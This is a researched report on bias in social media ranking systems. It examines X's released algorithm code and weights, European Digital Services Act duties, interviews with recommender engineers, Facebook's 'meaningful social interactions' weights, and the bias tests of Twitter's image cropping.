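| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The 48-hour age limit |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, while X sets the values elsewhere | The 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside model or service | Grok's labels |
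| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

An outsider tracing the paying user's reply through the feed can fully check the age limit, the removal of duplicates and the positions of advertisements. Settings outside the code determine which of the 35 sources run and how much the two multipliers lower the score, since 0.75 is only a default. The replier's checkmark status, Grok's labels and the 15 predictions about the viewer come from outside services. An outsider can therefore tell from the code that the checkmark goes into the ranking model, but not whether it helps the reply.

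In all, the audit found 13 dead-ends.

| Missing | Number | What outsiders can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models and the scores that feed them | 4 | How much each fact about a post or author counts |
| The model, definitions and codes behind Grok's labels | 3 | How a post earns a label |
| Lists and products that X keeps outside the release | 4 | Which posts X selects for extra distribution, and who gets the other kinds of checkmark |
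| Live settings | 2 | Which reactions X rewards and which components run |

X's software can give extra distribution to "evergreen" posts, for example, by looking for them through additional routes, including one that crosses national borders. These routes are off by default and have the names of experiments. If X turns them on, some posts, chosen by criteria that nobody outside the company knows, get more chances to be seen.

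### Thirty weights set to zero

When Twitter first released its code in 2023, Musk said that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The 2025 release doesn't allow this, because all 30 of the weights that combine the model's predictions are set to 0.0. With those values, every post gets the same score:

score = 0 × p₁ + 0 × p₂ + … = 0

X's staff set the weights for ranking posts while the system is running, and the published code only limits their range. For 22 of the 30 weights, that range is −10,000 to 10,000, so the same code could reward replies heavily or punish them.

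The released code could rank the insulting post from the earlier example above the puppy picture, or below it. Knowing the multipliers doesn't help much, because outsiders can't calculate the scores being multiplied. They can work out that the paying user's reply keeps 56% of its score, but not what that score is. The release therefore couldn't show whether X's objective favoured provocative posts, which is the main question about implicit bias in its feed.

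The released code was more informative about explicit political bias. Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral, and X could easily have used this label to apply a multiplier to one side's posts. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it in the release. This is good evidence about the published code, though services that X hasn't released could use the label.

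The software can also log how many left, right and neutral posts it has served to each viewer. Logging is off by default. If X turned it on, the company had a running record of the political balance of its feeds and could hardly call a lasting tilt unforeseeable. Bekavac and Mayer add that inferring the politics of identifiable users comes close to processing a category of data that European privacy law specially protects.

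### What the checkmark bought

Twitter's blue checkmark once marked accounts that the company had verified as authentic and notable. On X, users get one by paying for a Premium subscription. The code published in March 2023 multiplied the score of a paying author's post by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. For a viewer who followed neither author, a paying author's post with a score of 0.04 would rise to 0.08 and overtake a non-paying author's post at 0.07.

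The 2023 code also exempted paying users from a rule that a post could normally reach a stranger only if someone in that stranger's network had liked it or followed its author. A version from July 2023 gave a smaller boost, of 1.1 or 1.3 times, to creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

These boosts were explicit bias, but they could also have caused an implicit political tilt if one side bought more checkmarks. They may have contributed to the right's advantage in February 2023, since that advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for verification and two other factors. But X published the code at the end of March, so it may have added the boosts after the researchers collected the feeds.

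By September 2025, X had deleted the boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. Bekavac and Mayer found three less direct links between payment and reach:

- The ranking model receives the author's checkmark status as an input.
- The model also receives a reputation score, and the calculation of that score gives verified accounts the highest possible starting value.
- An older recommendation service places paying users' posts ahead of all others by default, and the released code for push notifications still calls it.

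An engineer who sets a multiplier decides who benefits, but whether a model input raises or lowers a post's score depends on what the model has learned. If the 2023 boosts brought paying accounts many loyal readers, a model trained on those readers' reactions might keep predicting high engagement for paying accounts after staff had deleted the boosts. An explicit bias would then have become an implicit one. Researchers could test this by scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark, but they would need the model. X's rewritten ranking model may not use the checkmark at all, since the company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature.

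### Labels from a language model

In the 2023 code, one classifier for abusive posts was based on BERT, a kind of language model older and much smaller than Grok. X published the classifier's training code and eight labels but withheld the training data and learned weights. A researcher with access to such a classifier could change one word of a post at a time and see when the score crossed the threshold, and anyone who repeated the test would get the same scores.

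By 2025, Grok was supplying some of these judgements. The code can attach 13 Grok annotations to each post, but the release doesn't include the prompts that produce them. It also doesn't define the labels, so an auditor can't tell whether a particular label is a mistake.

A label's name is a poor guide to its meaning. For example, Meta's AI agent Muse reports some web addresses as blocked by a "safety blocklist". According to files a third party posted in September 2026, the list includes the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

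Grok may also give a different answer when asked about the same post again. X's software gets the annotations once and stores them, so a chance result can affect a post for as long as it circulates. Suppose Grok would call a borderline post spam in 30% of attempts, and did so on the attempt that X stored. An auditor who ran the model again would have a 70% chance of seeing no spam label and might wrongly conclude that X had altered the result. Bekavac and Mayer argue that auditors therefore need the stored labels as well as the prompts and the model.

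This is a serious obstacle to reviewing a single decision, but less of one to measuring bias between groups. Random variation would largely average out over a large sample of stored labels, so researchers could have people judge the same posts and compare how often Grok wrongly marked posts in each language or dialect as spam.

### What X has published since

X's rewritten code from January 2026 is in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse. According to PPC Land, Musk promised to update the new code every four weeks. X had acknowledged in its notes to the older code that a top-level build file was missing, so outsiders couldn't simply build and run the whole system. In May 2026, X added a version of the ranking process that people can run themselves.

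The August 2026 update disclosed much more. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reprints a TechCrunch report, says the new codebase is 10 to 15 times its previous size. The codebase includes the filters and, most importantly, the weights. Social Media Today listed the main weights.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
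| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These figures fill the most important gap in the 2025 release, at least for the new system. As the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights apply to predicted chances for one viewer, not to counts of reactions. A 0.001% chance that the viewer will report a post cancels out a chance of about 0.5% that the same viewer will like it. Many people soon misread the weights, concluding from 234 / 0.5 = 468 that one report cancels out 468 likes.

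The code also contains rules that researchers could hardly identify from feeds alone. One lowers the scores of an author's repeated posts. The blog post gives the multipliers as 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and 34%, with a minimum of 25%, which fit this formula for an author's nth post:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

A news outlet's fourth post therefore needs almost three times the score of another author's first post to rank equally high. Milli and colleagues could only infer from Twitter's 2023 feeds that news outlets lost reach because they posted so often. The 2026 code can't confirm what happened in 2023, but it shows how such a loss can arise from a rule that doesn't mention news.

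X also applies stricter visibility rules to recommended posts than to posts from accounts the viewer follows, which are exempt from 26 checks. Some of these checks use spam classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch more innocent posts. When an author is wrongly labelled, one with many followers can still reach them, but a newcomer who depends on recommendations loses most of their potential audience. According to Mick, large accounts are also exempt from automatic labels that can mark a reply as spam for 30 days. That exemption is deliberate, while the harm to newcomers may be a side effect.

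Comments in the code sometimes explain its purpose. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment quotes the electoral law behind it. An auditor who saw only the feed might have mistaken the filter's effect for political favouritism.

Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as several Slashdot readers pointed out in August. A month earlier, Musk had promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check it against the running system, according to the Taiwanese news site TechNews. The third parties would have to repeat the check often, since Mick recorded five different weights for "not interested" between August and December. Mick also found that the public code lacked the last switch for X's penalty on posts that fish for replies.

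The code also doesn't show everything a model has learned. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from a German media research institute, argues that Musk no longer needs to have programmers write his politics into the algorithm. The model has learned to treat posts with many reactions as interesting, and the comment holds that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions by provoking anger. The argument is plausible, and although reading the code can't test it, running the model might. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can run the ranker. If it is the same model X uses, researchers could give it matched left-wing and right-wing posts and compare the scores.

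The tool that X released in August may help too. Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that shows any labels on their account or posts. Hutchinson quotes the company's aim of letting people find out "whether the system is fair". One person's file can't show that, but researchers could compare groups if thousands of people donated their files. People who suspect a shadowban would probably be more willing to donate, which could bias the sample.

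### What European law requires

X publishes its code voluntarily and could stop, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes legal duties on companies. The strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of the recommender system in plain language |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and elections that come from the recommender's design |
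| 35 | Reduce those risks |
| 38 | Offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling users |
| 40 | Explain the system's design and logic to regulators on request, and give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks |

Article 27 is of limited use for finding implicit bias. A platform can explain that replies affect ranking without giving their weight, and that weight may determine whether angry posts rank first. Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant because they require a company to assess harmful effects, including those nobody intended. A company that has done this will also find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen a bias.

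Article 40 could give researchers access to what X left out of its 2025 release. It doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. They suggest that researchers use the gaps in the released code to make precise requests, such as for the live weights, a sample of Grok's stored labels, or scores for matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

In practice, researchers have struggled to get even public data from X. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists deceptive use of the paid checkmark and an inadequate archive of advertisements among the breaches. The remaining breach concerned researchers, who could no longer collect data independently and faced many obstacles in X's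 own procedure for granting access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would deal with the checkmark and 90 to remedy the other two breaches. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected. The Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, so the case took at least 17 months, during which X changed its ranking many times.

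None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission objected that the checkmark misled users about who was verified, but didn't rule on whether buying one increased a user's reach. The European consumer organisation BEUC has since argued that posts boosted through a subscription should carry an advertising label.

Tracing a bias to a design choice could also matter in court. American and European law both protect platforms, within limits, from liability for what their users post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection doesn't cover a platform's design decisions, such as a boost for paying accounts. In 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether the American protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

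### The case for secrecy

Companies give two main reasons for keeping ranking and moderation systems secret. The code, weights and experimental results are trade secrets that rivals could copy. Publishing moderation rules and thresholds would also help spammers and propagandists evade them. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.95, someone who knows the threshold and can run the classifier can reword a post until it scores 0.94.

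The trade-secret argument looks weaker now that X has published its weights. A competitor can copy the formula but not X's users or the records of their behaviour, and one Slashdot reader argued that the code is of little use without them. Still, a company might reasonably want to protect the results of years of experiments, and X's decision doesn't prove that its rivals could safely publish their own weights.

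The argument about manipulation is stronger. Within days of X's August release, Social Media Today was advising brands to optimise their posts for resharing. By December, according to Mick, the code referred to a check for "copy link bait", meaning posts that ask people to copy the link. X may have planned this check anyway, but one would expect it if authors had begun to exploit the published weight of 20.

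Secrecy doesn't prevent manipulation either, because authors can discover what works by trial and error. Secrecy also favors those who can run many trials. An ordinary user whose posts lose reach learns much less from a few attempts than a marketing agency does from thousands.

Both arguments apply mainly to publishing everything for everyone, and much less to letting vetted researchers examine weights, thresholds and stored labels under confidentiality rules, as Article 40 allows for non-public data. Some risk of leaks would remain. But if companies alone decide what to withhold, outsiders can't tell whether a component was left out to protect users from spammers or to shield the company from criticism.

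## What engineers and designers say about their influence

Published weights show what a platform rewards, and audits show who benefits, but neither shows whether the people who chose the weights expected that result. Few researchers have asked them. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, attributes this partly to the strict non-disclosure agreements that companies impose on their staff. There seems to be no large survey of platform engineers on whether they consider their rankings neutral or how much they think they influence what users see. The evidence comes from a few interview and workshop studies on related subjects, such as how developers write code and how they deal with fairness.

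### Developers' wishes and A/B tests

In 2017 and 2018, Roth and Poiroux interviewed 31 people from 29 organisations who built recommender systems for music, books, hotels, news and other things (*L’écriture guidée du code*, 2022). Many of the developers wanted to influence users' tastes. One who worked on a book service hoped to show people that there was more to reading than Harry Potter and the bestselling novelist Guillaume Musso. Another who worked on news gave older items a small penalty and added some randomness so that readers would come across subjects outside their usual interests.

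These developers saw themselves as shaping what people see, but Roth and Poiroux found no sign that a wish to do so affected how the developers chose between versions of their code. The developers usually kept whichever version did best in an A/B test, as measured by audience, retention, satisfaction, clicks or revenue. At a restaurant service, every change that directly affected customers had to produce a statistically significant result. Roth and Poiroux compare the process to evolution, in which developers supply the mutations and users' reactions select among them.

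Selection of this kind can produce a bias that no developer proposed. Suppose engineers try twenty changes, none aimed at any group. Ten happen to each move two percentage points of reach from small accounts to large ones, and the other ten do the opposite. If 60% of the changes that help large accounts pass the test, and 40% of those that help small accounts, the platform adopts six of the first kind and four of the second. Small accounts lose a net four points of reach, and every engineer can truthfully say they did not intend it.

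People chose what the tests measure, but the developers rarely argued about these measures, and Roth and Poiroux did not study how the organisations had picked them. The interviews therefore leave out the choice that matters most for implicit bias. Roth and Poiroux also relied on what developers told them about their work and did not observe the work itself.

### What practitioners and users mean by fairness

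People can only look for a bias if they have some idea of what a fair system would do. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) compared the ideas of fairness held by 10 practitioners at a Chinese platform for ordering meals and other local services with those of 20 users. They held the interviews in April and May 2021. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects.

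| | What practitioners emphasised | What users emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Information of equal quality for all users, and equal exposure for equally good items | The same price for everyone, and no paying for a higher place in the list |
| Transparency | Explaining the whole process, as far as accuracy and trade secrets allow | Knowing which personal data the system uses, and what went wrong after a bad result |
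| Trust | Checking merchants, collecting ratings and removing fake reviews | No unhygienic food, counterfeit brands, fake ratings or secret deals with merchants |

The practitioners recognised their influence. One architect said that recommending poor information to someone who is bad at judging it amounts to giving that person poor resources. Several worried that a ranking designed only for accuracy would give most of the exposure to a few popular items. One product manager thought it natural that a few clearly better items would rise to the top. That may often be true, but items can also rise by luck, so this assumption makes it easy to overlook a bias.

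They cared about fairness mainly for the health of the platform, because merchants who get no exposure leave. Engineers therefore measured the exposure of rarely recommended items, while product managers tried to balance fairness against the platform's targets. Users cared more about how the platform treated them personally. One user suspected that people with iPhones sometimes paid more for the same thing, but measuring how evenly merchants share exposure cannot show whether this is true.

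The practitioners also attached short explanations to recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating", and expected them to increase trust. Many users had not noticed them or found them uninformative. One user wanted an explanation mainly when a recommendation was bad, to learn whether the system was incompetent or made mistakes on purpose for profit, which is in effect the difference between implicit and explicit bias.

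The practitioners said they lacked accepted ways to measure trust and some kinds of fairness, which held them back. They also feared that simpler, more transparent models would be less accurate. These findings apply only partly to social media, because a meal-ordering service raises few questions about political speech.

### A tenth of the working week

Engineers at larger companies describe similar problems. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people over three weeks in 2022. The interviewees built recommender systems at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The researchers asked about recent projects first and fairness only later, to see how central fairness was to people's own descriptions of their jobs.

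All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half of it on building and checking models. They knew that their work affected people. One said that discrimination by a system with millions of users "might greatly affect their lives". They looked for unequal treatment of creators by region, gender or religion, for worse recommendations for some groups of users, and for popular items that kept gaining exposure because they were popular. One also wanted to demote products that government subsidies had made artificially cheap. None of the examples that Yan and colleagues quote concerns political viewpoints, which most audits of X have examined.

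The order in which different teams join a project helps explain how a bias can go unnoticed:

1. Before anyone builds a model, the legal team decides which data the engineers may not use.
2. The engineers guess where unfairness might arise, usually from experience, and write measures to test their guesses.
3. They search the model's results by hand for anything unexpected.
4. They try the model on real users, and only then does the company's fairness team usually get involved.

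Records of past behaviour can't fully show how people will react to a new ranking, so some biases appear only in the last step. One engineer said it was "not rare" to find another bias after launch. By the end of a typical project, the engineers had written more than five new measures.

The number of possible groups makes the search harder. Dividing users by 50 countries, ten languages, five age bands and two genders gives 5,000 groups. If an engineer compared each group with the average at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 250 would seem to be treated differently even if the ranking treated them all alike. Two participants said they could not check thousands of groups, and one of them added that most of the training data was too sparse.

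Engineers also leave some known problems unfixed. Most participants could decide for themselves whether to follow the fairness team's advice. One would normally agree to remove a single input from a model, but said that anything requiring a lot of work needed a "broader discussion". Easy repairs are therefore more likely to be made than important ones. For example, if the fairness team objects to a model's use of gender, an engineer can delete that input in an afternoon, but the weight the model gives to replies stays the same.

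The participants treated system failures, but not unfairness, as emergencies. One feared that an untested method of reducing bias could badly damage a model's performance. Another wished for more time to work on fairness but understood why the organisation put other measures first. These engineers mostly accepted their employers' priorities and didn't describe themselves as powerless.

### Divided responsibility

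People who work on moderation sounded more frustrated. Blackwell held six online workshops with 33 people in June and July 2022. Eighteen of them had worked at technology companies such as Meta, Twitter, Google and TikTok, and most of the others were academics or worked for civil society groups. In each workshop, participants listed and ranked the obstacles to good moderation, mapped the current process and planned a better one.

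They stressed that moderation can't be neutral and that platforms have to choose their values. A former Meta researcher had heard criticism from inside and outside the company that moderation policies favoured white people. Staff who hear such criticism almost certainly know that their rules might be biased.

The participants mostly blamed executives, investors and the pursuit of growth. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement", which everyone there was trying to increase. This is not always true, since the alternative rankings in the experiment by Stray and colleagues slightly increased the time people spent on X. But a manager who believes it and whose performance review depends on engagement has a good reason not to try to reduce harm. Disabato also said that reviews at Facebook rewarded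 new features more than patient work with outsourced moderators.

Executives could also overrule specialists. Del Harvey, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, recalled that Dick Costolo, then the chief executive, wanted to replace the block button with a mute button because his friends had told him Twitter didn't need blocking. Those friends probably needed protection from harassment less than some other users did. Twitter made the change and reversed it about six hours later.

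A data scientist who had worked at Facebook said that people notice immediately when a platform wrongly removes a post, but the harm from leaving abuse up builds slowly and is hard to measure. The data scientist called the result "an implicit bias, where we tend to do nothing". If that is right, the bias mainly harms the people targeted by abusive posts.

The two studies give different pictures of company lawyers. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed liked working with them because they gave clear answers and explained the risks. In Blackwell's workshops, the former Meta researcher complained that lawyers resisted research and projects that could have had a large impact. This may be because an engineer who asks which data to avoid is reducing the company's legal risk, while a researcher who measures a harm may be adding to it. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that found organisations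 sometimes avoid looking for unfairness for this reason.

Even without such pressure, dividing up the work makes it hard for anyone to see the whole effect. Suppose a platform wrongly removes many posts in one dialect. One team wrote the rule, another trained the classifier on labels from contractors, and a third set the threshold so that reviewers could keep up with the flagged posts. Everyone may have done the job they were given, and none of them chose to remove more posts in that dialect. The contractors are the most likely to notice the pattern, but Blackwell's participants described them as cut off from the rest of the company, with little say in the tools they use.

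Product designers, who plan the screens and buttons, also influence the ranking without writing its code. If a designer moves the "not interested" button from a menu to the post itself, more people will probably press it, and the model will learn from different reactions. The engineer who set that button's weight in the ranking may not have expected this change.

Mark Handel, then a researcher at Meta, said that people who call on companies to release "the algorithm" misunderstand the problem. In his experience there were hundreds of algorithms, with properties "that we don't understand, even inside the company". This plausibly explains how an effect can surprise everyone at a company.

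### Unaware, powerless or unwilling

Employees who say they didn't intend a bias may be describing very different situations. Better tests, or a fairness team that joined sooner, might have helped the engineers who found hidden biases only after launch.

Disabato said that company leaders had told some of her colleagues to remove, as fake, accounts that had only criticised a government. This bias was explicit, although the staff who carried it out did not want it. Better tests would not have helped them, because they already knew what was wrong. They felt torn about it but had no authority to refuse.

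Many of the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study fall between these cases. They knew that their systems could treat people unfairly and had some freedom to act, but put other work first. This was reckless if the problem was serious and they had no good reason to leave it alone, even if their managers would have made the same choice.

Outright denial of responsibility is rare in these four studies, though it was more common in the healthcare interviews described earlier. Leaving decisions to A/B tests can also obscure responsibility. A developer who says that users chose the winning version leaves out that people decided to compare the versions by clicks.

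Blaming executives is often fair, because they set the targets, but it can also be convenient, since nearly everyone in a company can point to someone higher up. Even Harvey, a former vice president, told a story about her chief executive. The chief executives had no chance to reply in Blackwell's workshops, so the workshops can't establish how much freedom their staff had.

### How far to trust the answers

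Small interview studies can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but they are poor at showing how common it is. All 11 of Yan and colleagues' participants spent a tenth of their time or less on fairness. Yet if 24% of all such engineers spent more than that, a random sample of 11 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05

The sample wasn't random either, and Yan and colleagues think people who care about fairness were probably more likely to take part. If so, engineers in general may spend even less time on fairness, and fewer of them may find it as rewarding as some participants did. Roth and Poiroux approached 188 people to get 31 interviews. Only one of the 27 women they contacted agreed, so their study can't show whether women in these jobs notice different problems.

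Employees also have reasons to be careful about what they say. Some of Yan and colleagues' participants worried about revealing confidential information, so the researchers let people choose written notes instead of a recording. Of the 16 people who let Blackwell name them, only one worked for a major technology company at the time, compared with 11 of the 17 who stayed anonymous. Blackwell had worked at Facebook and Twitter and at first approached only industry staff she already knew. This probably made them more candid, but it may also have selected people who shared her concerns. Outsourced moderators, who had the most to lose, are largely missing.

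Admissions that embarrass an employer deserve more weight than statements of good intentions. All ten practitioners in Chen and colleagues' study emphasised their attention to privacy, but they would probably have done so whether or not their platform protected it well. An engineer gains little by admitting that less than a tenth of the working week goes to fairness, so that admission is more credible. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because someone who knows about a secret boost for certain accounts has good reason not to mention it.

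Researchers could test foresight more directly, without relying on engineers' memory or candour. Before a company tries a new weight, it could ask the engineers to write down which groups of authors they expect to gain or lose reach, and by how much. Researchers could then compare these predictions with the A/B test results.

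## What companies knew about the effects of their designs

Large platforms don't seem to publish such predictions, but memos, test results and announcements from the time can show what staff expected or had already found. Their authors, unlike people in interviews, didn't yet know how things would turn out. These records make it possible to sort the effects of a design into four groups:

- Staff warned of the effect before launch.
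- The company tested for the effect and missed it.
- The company learned of the effect after launch, and then kept or changed the design.
- The company intended the effect.

A single change can have one effect that everyone wanted and another that nobody expected, so the same design can appear in several groups.

### A new objective in a month

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as a feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

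Another, less public reason was that the company's staff feared users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that recorded this fear and a decline in likes, comments and reshares through 2017. Both reasons may have been sincere. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

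Staff had just over a month to decide how much each reaction should count. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that people cared more about who responded than about how. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, to predict how many new posts the people who received them would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each reaction encouraged people to keep posting.

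| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant once it had about five different words, so an insult could score as many points as a message of condolence. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting shared only a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

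Suppose a baby photo gets 100 likes and two significant comments from friends, whose interactions count in full. It earns 160 points. A post attacking a politician gets 20 likes, ten angry reactions and eight significant comments. It earns 310 points if the interactions come from friends, 155 if they come from members of a shared group and 93 if they come from strangers. The multipliers gave some protection against quarrels between strangers, but they would have helped less when someone reshared a politician's post and friends argued underneath it.

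A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested three versions of different strengths on some users before launch. Like other A/B tests, these couldn't show how publishers and political parties would adapt their posts.

### What Facebook expected

Facebook foresaw that publishers would lose traffic. Axios reported in January 2018 that Pages, which publishers and other organisations use to post, would probably reach fewer people and send less traffic to outside sites. In the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local community forums. These figures cover traffic from all sources, so Facebook may not have caused the whole decline.

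Brad Parscale, who led digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump videos. Breitbart's heavy loss is consistent with his claim, but Topix lost even more, and Parscale dated the decline of political videos to mid-2017, before MSI existed. He also said Facebook executives told Republicans in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation. If so, Facebook had an aim it had not emphasised in public, but that wouldn't show that it set out to reduce conservatives' reach.

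The closest thing to a staff warning before launch concerned emoji reactions, which Facebook began counting as five likes each in 2017. The reasoning, according to Nieman Lab (2021), was that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger emotional impression than a like. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a staff member warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and inadvertently let in more spam and abuse. A colleague replied, "It's possible," as Reason reports. Researchers suspected the flaw quickly, but perhaps only after the weight had taken effect. The 2018 scale also gave emoji reactions five points.

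### What Facebook learned afterwards

MSI worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but a Facebook researcher found a related pattern. The researcher's November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. This correlation doesn't establish that the ranking was the cause, because a provocative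 headline can attract both clicks and angry comments.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of MSI. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. If these accounts are right, a party that stayed positive lost reach to rivals that attacked it, although nobody at Facebook had intended this.

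Parties also have an incentive to blame Facebook for their own tone. Spanish politics had other sources of hostility. A security firm measured a 43% rise in insults and threats over 15 months on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society, but that period followed clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before MSI began.

Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests on posts about civic matters and health, weakening this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that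 Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but had said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition treated a fall in MSI as a loss. But the researchers had complained that MSI had come to count hostile arguments as meaningful interactions. If they were right, a successful fix might well lower MSI.

Facebook acted faster when MSI threatened its user numbers. In April 2018, it found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. The change for civic and health posts came about a year and a half after the November 2018 memo on outrage. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Facebook's priorities probably explain much of the difference, but a fall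 in daily users is also easier to measure than a change in the tone of politics.

### Five points for anger

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Reason. Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight in ranking to 1.5 points and then, from about October 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and in a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, they said they had consulted the communications department about which number was "more externally defendable", so both the research and concern for the company's reputation influenced the choice.

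Some commentators thought the press had made too much of the five points Facebook gave to an "angry" reaction. The Cato Institute pointed out that "love" also got five points and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the press had turned an unintended consequence into a story about stoking anger for profit. The equal weights support the view that Facebook wanted to reward strong feeling in general.

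"Love" was a popular reaction, but it added points only to the posts that received it, such as wedding photos. A useful post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while a post with 60 likes and 20 angry reactions earned 160, because each angry reaction counted as much as five likes.

Reason notes that people can be justifiably angry about a video of police abuse or the suppression of a protest, and setting the weight to zero removed the bonus from such posts too. Reactions mean different things in different countries. In December 2019, an employee wrote that people in Myanmar take "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet Facebook was still counting it like any other reaction.

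### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter tested its image-cropping system for racial and gender bias before release and found none. From 2018, the system cropped photographs to a uniform size so that more tweets would fit on the screen. It used a saliency model, trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people will look first. The model scored every point on a grid, and the software cropped the photograph around the highest-scoring point.

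Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the early test. Staff put two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest score. They did this 200 times for each pairing: white and Black people, white and Indian people, white and Asian people, and men and women.

In September 2020, users began posting examples that suggested Twitter's image cropping was racially biased. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes a picture of a video call in which the preview showed a white man and left out his Black colleague. When users combined photographs of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, the preview seemed to favour McConnell however they arranged the two, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). A few striking pictures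 can't establish a systematic bias, though, and when one user ran 92 trials with standard portraits, the crop favoured Black faces.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the company's test on a larger scale. All three worked at Twitter. They used photographs of celebrities and drew 10,000 random pairs for each comparison between two groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as distances from an even split, which correspond to these shares:

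| Comparison | Share of pairs in which the crop favoured the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |

The widest gap was between white women and Black men, at 63.5%. The margin of error of one percentage point accounts only for random sampling within this collection. The smallest group had just 213 photographs, so a different set could have given noticeably different results.

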